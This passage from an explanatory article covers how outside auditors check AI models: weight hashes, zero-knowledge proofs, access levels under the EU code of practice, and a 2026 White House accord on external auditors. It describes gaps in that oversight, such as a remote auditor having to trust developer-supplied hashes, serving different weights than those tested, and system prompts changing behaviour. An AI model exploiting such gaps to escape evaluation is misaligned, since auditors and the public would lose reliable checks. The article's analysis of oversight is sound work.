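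A researcher with open weights can check the file by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The researcher can't tell from this hash whether a company's website runs the same model. If the developer gives an on-site auditor access to both the weights being tested and the servers that customers use, the auditor could compare the hashes of the two sets of weights. An auditor with only a remote interface has to rely on the developer for the hashes.

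Honest developers can cause the same problem. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change substantially between its evaluation and its release. The same weights can also behave differently under another system prompt, so the auditor needs to know the prompt too.

Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a reading came from a particular set of weights, without revealing those weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

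### What the rules require

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues write that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which they match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. On their reading, an evaluator could receive appropriate access without seeing any activations. They also write that under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their proposal concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't settle how much access an audit of sycophancy would justify.

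Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire external auditors in a White House accord they signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, and have the external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board is to oversee all of this.

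The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The promises are voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A bill that would make audits compulsory, the FRONTIER Act, has been before the House of Representatives since July.

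None of these three accounts of the accord mentions access to activations. An auditor could assess a company's controls by reading its records and testing the model's replies, without measuring any trait inside the model. But if one of those controls is an activation readout, the auditor can't properly test it without at least the projections, and will have to negotiate for them in its contract.
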